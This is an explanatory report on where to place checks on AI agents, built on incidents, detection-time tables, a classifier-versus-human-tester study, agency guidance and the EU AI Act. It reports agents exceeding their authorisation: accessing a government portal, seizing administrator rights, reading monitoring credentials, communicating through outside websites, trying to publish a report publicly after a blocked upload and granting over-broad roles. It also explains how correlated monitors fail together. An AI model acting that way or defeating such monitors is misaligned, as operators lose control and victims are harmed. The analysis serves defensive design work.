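The first delay happened because both OpenAI and the agency failed to detect the access. The failure to act over the next 29 days mattered more to the victim than any delay inside OpenAI, because the flaw stayed open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full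 public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI was now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge.

### Attacks by other people's agents

In several later cases, an outside attacker controlled the agent. The victim can't sandbox such an agent or put a runtime check in its loop, so the only defences left are those of the systems under attack.

The AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent seeking its cloud credentials, but related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, said on 30 October that an attacker using "offensive agentic techniques" had got into its internal systems and accessed customers' names and email addresses. The company's statement, as quoted in Infosecurity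 Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*, does not specify which control detected the attacker or how long detection took.

Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* summarises a television interview with David Kennedy, a security consultant and former hacker for the US National Security Agency. He said agents had broken into an unnamed customer of his, copied its data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. He said the company noticed about four and a half hours later, when its systems began to fail. This is the most alarming account and the least certain, and nobody has independently verified it. If it is accurate, an alert within 30 minutes, which is OpenAI's target, would have come too late, and only an automatic block could have stopped the attack.

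### Detection times

| Incident and start | What noticed it first | Harm by then | Time until noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on the internet, 26 May | An internal team | Unauthorised access | About the same time | None reported |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package store, 26 June | Security monitoring | Agents had administrator rights | About a day | Run continued; store offline after 8 more days |
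| Hugging Face break-in, 11 July | Hugging Face | Stolen data and credentials | 5 days at most | OpenAI made the link 9 days after the start |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems, 9 July | Security monitoring | Agents had administrator rights | 10 days | Runs began to stop after 5½ hours |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | Review of old transcripts | Stolen data and credentials | Up to about 3 months | Tests stopped at once; notifications began 3 days after the last discovery |
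| Package on PyPI, one of those three | PyPI's security systems | 15 systems had run it | About an hour | Automatic removal |
| AISI's test, 25 July | Network monitoring | None found | Up to 3 days | All runs stopped within an hour |
| Malicious code in AISI's test | A human maintainer | None | Before approval | Refused |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI's review of old runs | Non-public files read | Up to 54 days | Government told 29 days later |

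The maintainer's refusal is the only entry in which a check stopped the harmful action before it took effect. The entries don't show how often such checks work, because an action blocked early usually leaves no victim to notify and nothing to announce. The public record therefore consists mostly of cases in which the early checks were missing or failed. For example, documents about the Medicare case show that the same agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. That failure probably became public only because the agent succeeded elsewhere.

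Even successful actions may stay hidden for a long time. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until after Reuters revealed it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). Independent investigators later found more than ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate during a test, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*.

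The security company Manifold keeps a list of public incidents in which agents did harm their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list held 59 cases at the end of October, with a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold sells security for AI agents, but its count is probably too low, if anything, because it can't include undisclosed incidents.

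## How should oversight be divided among the placements?

If one check misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, the pair will miss 2% only if the misses are independent, meaning that the second check misses the same share of the actions that got past the first as it does of the rest. In practice, the combined rate is often higher because the same actions get past both. A company therefore needs checks that fail for different reasons, and each has to be placed where the information it needs is available.

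### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers can be used to check for independence, because a tester and auto mode's classifier both judged each dangerous command. Anthropic reported the totals, as well as the 800 commands that only the classifier stopped and the six that only the tester stopped. Subtraction gives the other two figures, 137 and 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
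|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about

0.864 × 0.110 × 1,053 ≈ 100

commands. They actually missed 110, out of a possible maximum of 116.

Letting either the classifier or the testers block a command would therefore have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, mainly because the testers caught so little. Even if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They also did worse on those commands, catching 5%, compared with 15% of the ones the classifier blocked. Some commands probably looked less alarming to both. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so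 a few deceptive ones may explain much of the overlap in misses.

Each added check also brings its own false alarms. Suppose three checks each independently block 1% of harmless actions, and any of them can stop the agent. A task with 20 harmless actions would have a 45% chance of being interrupted, compared with 18% for a single check.

Putting the person after the classifier also gives them a very hard job. In the earlier example, 10 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, and the classifier blocked about 8 of them. A person who reviewed everything it allowed would have to find the other two among more than 9,900 calls.

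### When a person adds more

These figures don't apply to a rested expert who reviews a few important actions. If such an expert caught 80% of the dangerous commands, including 80% of those the classifier allowed, the expert and classifier together would miss only 23 of the 1,053. I assumed 80% for illustration because none of the studies measured such a reviewer.

An expert who reviews only a few requests a day should do better than the testers did on unfamiliar code. They may also know things that aren't in the classifier's input. For example, an engineer might refuse a request to delete an old database table because the billing program still uses it, even though nothing in the command or conversation mentions billing.

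Rest alone wouldn't be enough, because the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. A company should choose reviewers who know the system and give them evidence beyond the text of the command.

### Why layers fail together

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25%. Now suppose that a single fault disables both checks for 2% of harmful actions, while each still misses 5% overall. The pair then misses about 2.1%, more than eight times as much. Adding a third check with the same fault would only reduce this to 2.0%, so fixing the fault would help more.

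A shared credential can be one such cause. At OpenAI, many research workloads ran in separate containers but used the same credential for the internal package store. In June 2026, agents exploited a flaw in the store to gain administrator access with that credential. The secrets that agents read in July included credentials for the monitoring tool, so one theft could have threatened both detection and prevention.

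Two checks that use the same AI model may make the same mistakes. A misleading message that fools the agent may also fool a reviewer built on the same model. Using another company's model should help, but the two models may still have similar weaknesses because they were trained on similar text.

Checks that use different models can still fail together if they read the same information. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, for example, a report of what a command did was far more useful than a second opinion on its text would have been. Anthropic makes its classifier more independent by hiding the agent's explanations from it.

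One person can also be the reason several controls fail together. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the deceived employee would also have answered any permission prompt. At the online shop, the owner's login might control the network allowlist, the refund policy and the limit in the payment service, so anyone who stole it could remove all three. Two independent monitors that alert the same on-call engineer both depend on that engineer's decision. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was accurate, but staff let the run continue.

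After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. Its plan puts high-risk code in virtual machines with two separate layers of network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It also aims to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. The shop could apply the same idea to large refunds as follows:

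- The payment service prevents any refund above $100 without a manager's approval.
- A separate program detects odd patterns in the payment service's own records, which the agent can't edit.
- A manager can limit the damage by revoking the agent's credential, using a login that the agent has never had access to.

OpenAI adds that setting up these protections once isn't enough, because several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. Its planned automated tests could also measure how independent two checks are, if the company ran the same set of harmful actions through each check separately and filled in a table like the one for the testers.

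### Five questions about an action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then choosing suitable safeguards. To decide where the safeguards should sit, a company also needs to know how the harm would show up, who has the relevant facts and who controls the receiving system. That gives five questions:

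1. Can anyone undo the action? If not, a check has to block it or hold it before it takes effect. If there is a reliable way to undo it, monitoring may be enough.
2. How much damage can one action do? If it could ruin the company, the agent shouldn't have standing permission to do it. If each action can do only a little damage, a cap on the total may be more useful than reviewing every action.
3. Does the harm show in one call or only in a sequence? For a sequence, the check needs a record of earlier calls, possibly including those by other agents.
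4. Who has the relevant facts? The payment service has the refund history, but the delivery company has the parcel's status. The user may be the only one who knows which files are safe to delete.
5. Who controls the receiving system? If the company does, it can set hard limits there for every caller. If someone else does, the company may have to use the last point under its own control, such as its mail server, much as the market access rule puts checks with the broker and not the exchange.

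The last two answers will often differ. When they do, the party with the facts can supply the evidence and another system can enforce the decision, as with the manager's signed approval for the $900 refund.

### Applying the questions to four actions

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Where harm shows | Main control | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No, but reading alone rarely does damage | In what the agent does with the contents | Boundary that keeps secrets out of reach | Rules on what the agent may send after reading |
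| Sending data outside | No | In the combination of data and recipient | Boundary with an egress allowlist | Runtime check, with a person for sensitive data going to new recipients |
| Issuing a refund | Sometimes | In one call or across many | Limits in the payment service | Parcel check before the call, monitoring afterwards |
| Deleting a production database | Only from a backup | In one call | Database role without permission to delete | Delayed deletion and a separately controlled backup |

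An agent may read thousands of files a day, so asking a person about each one would be pointless. The company should keep files that the agent never needs, such as stored passwords, outside the sandbox. For sensitive files that it does need, a rule in the loop can restrict the messages the agent sends after reading them. A decoy password file that triggers an alert when opened would also be easy to add.

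For data leaving the company, the boundary and the runtime check can use different evidence. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude asked the user how to proceed. An allowlist, which checks only the destination, would also have stopped the leak if it excluded the site. But if the site were allowed because developers needed to download code from it, the report would have gone through.

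The limits in the payment service control the amount of a refund, and the parcel check compares the customer's story with the delivery company's record. Before approving a large refund, the manager should look for other evidence, such as a photo of the delivery. If the manager only rereads the delivery record, neither the parcel check nor the manager will catch a driver's mistake in it.

A production database needs the strictest control, because one command can destroy it. Anthropic reports that, in another internal session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. This supports having a runtime check, but a check that missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in the tester study shouldn't be a database's only protection.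 If the company needs to delete a database, an expert could approve a short-lived, single-use credential. The backup should have a different login, and ideally a different administrator.

Changes to permissions need similar care because they can weaken every other control. In a third case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch. Anthropic chose these three cases to promote auto mode, so they show what the classifier can catch but not how often it does.

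### Agents whose insides the company can't inspect

Suppose the shop buys a customer-service agent that runs on the vendor's servers. The shop can't put a runtime check in the agent's loop unless the vendor provides a way. It may also be unable to read the agent's reasoning, inspect its sandbox or find out when the vendor changes the model. The shop's own systems are therefore the safest place for the main controls.

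The payment service should give the vendor's agent its own credential, limited to refunds and subject to the usual caps. If the agent needs customer records, the shop can provide a service that returns one order at a time instead of giving the agent access to the whole database. Both controls work even if the vendor's safeguards fail. The shop should also keep the payment service's logs, because the vendor's logs may be incomplete or contain the same errors as its agent.

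The six agencies give an invented example of the harm that can occur without such limits. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing the work. A payment system that required a second person to release a payment would stop the payments in this example, regardless of what was in the logs.

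For outside components, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions, regular checks of those tools, and a registry of permitted agents. Any agent or key missing from the registry should get no access. Attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones, and agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The approved list helps with both problems, but an approved tool can still turn malicious if an attacker compromises its maker.

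The shop can also test what it can't inspect. Before launch, it could ask the agent for a $101 refund, a duplicate refund and another customer's order, and repeat the tests after updates. But an agent that passes these tests may still mishandle a later request, so good results wouldn't justify removing the limits in the payment service.

Buying a separate monitoring product may add less independence than it seems. If the agent and the monitor use the same underlying model, or send alerts through the same cloud account, they can fail together. The shop should ask both vendors which models and cloud accounts they use, and how quickly they will report an incident. In the Medicare case, the Australian government received a warning 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in.

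### What six cyber agencies recommend

Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's New Zealand partner. The guidance is advisory, and its recommendations cover all three placements as well as monitoring.

The guidance emphasizes least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. In one of its examples, an agent that installs software updates can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. With narrower permissions, it could have installed the update but not deleted the logs. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

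They advise isolating high-risk agents from other systems and preventing agents from writing to their own logs. They also want several independent monitoring systems to compare an agent's reports with system records. A human should approve any high-impact action beforehand, they say, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions qualify.

This is sound advice, but it leaves open much of the question of where oversight should sit. The agencies recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, without ranking them for a company that can't afford them all. They call for a central policy decision on every request, but a harness, a network proxy or the payment service could each enforce that decision. A rule in the harness would satisfy the advice on human approval, although a script that bypassed the harness could also bypass the approval.

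The role of AI reviewers is also unclear. The guidance suggests having a second agent check new tasks and several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. It doesn't require those agents to use different models, so their agreement could add little to a single approval.

The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this strictly would have little use for the advice on high-impact actions. But many companies already use agents for more than the agencies recommend, so that advice is probably more useful to them than the general warning.

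### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules on human oversight and logs that apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery (Annex I). The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants usually would be.

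Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, divides oversight measures into two types. The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. The law allows either type or both, depending on the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it.

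The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The confirmations need to be separate because a second person who simply accepts the first person's answer adds almost nothing.

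*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, and they support investigations after an incident. The article doesn't require a system to act on a log entry or stop a harmful action.

Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers all the main duties for high-risk systems, so it postpones the rules on human oversight as well as those on logs.

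Article 14 distinguishes its two types of measure by who is responsible, not by where the check sits. A provider could build a sandbox, a runtime check or a stop button into its product, and a deployer could add a network filter or a limit in its own database. The receiving system may also belong to a third party, such as a bank, and Article 14 wouldn't necessarily require the bank to limit the agent's payments.

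The law's introductory notes come closest to a preference about placement, though they help with interpretation and don't create duties by themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage that calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override. An operating-system limit might meet that description if the agent couldn't turn it off, but an instruction in the agent's prompt wouldn't.

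It may also be hard to tell whether a company complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance tests, such as checklists, don't work well for the requirement that oversight be effective. An auditor can easily confirm that a product has an approval button and trained reviewers, but those reviewers could still approve 86% of dangerous commands.

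Logs have a similar weakness. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss many failures in how people delegate and oversee work. In the case of OpenAI's alert of 27 June, a log might contain every action the agents took, but an investigator would also need to know who decided to let the run continue, what that person had seen and why they thought it was safe.

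### Human approval against the measured record

The agencies' call for human approval makes sense for rare actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, but their examples also include network egress (sending traffic out of the system). If a company asked a person to approve every outgoing connection, it would recreate the approval fatigue that led Anthropic and OpenAI to introduce AI reviewers. An allowlist should handle routine connections so that people review only unusual ones.

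Even a narrow definition of "high-impact" can produce too many approval requests. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would need 80 approvals a day. That is well past the 50 prompts after which the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Requests spread across a working day may be less tiring than prompts in a single session, but 80 is still a lot for one reviewer. The company could share the work among several experts or use hard limits to block some of the actions.

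Cost gives another way to decide which approvals to keep. A review is worth its cost when

amount at risk × share of bad requests × catch rate > cost of the review

Suppose one in 40 of the shop's refund requests is bad and a manager's review costs $2. If the manager catches 80% of the bad requests, review pays for itself on refunds above $100. If the manager catches only 13.6%, as the testers did, that threshold rises to about $590.

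Even a poor reviewer can be worth paying for when an action could be very damaging. If a mistaken database deletion would cost $500,000 and one request in 1,000 is a mistake, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of these mistakes saves an average of $68 per request. But the reviewer would still approve most of the mistakes, so the company would also need the delayed deletion and the separate backup.

The shop can measure how well its manager catches false claims by adding a few invented ones to the real requests each month and counting how many the manager refuses. The manager may well approve some, so the payment service would have to recognise these test claims and never pay them.
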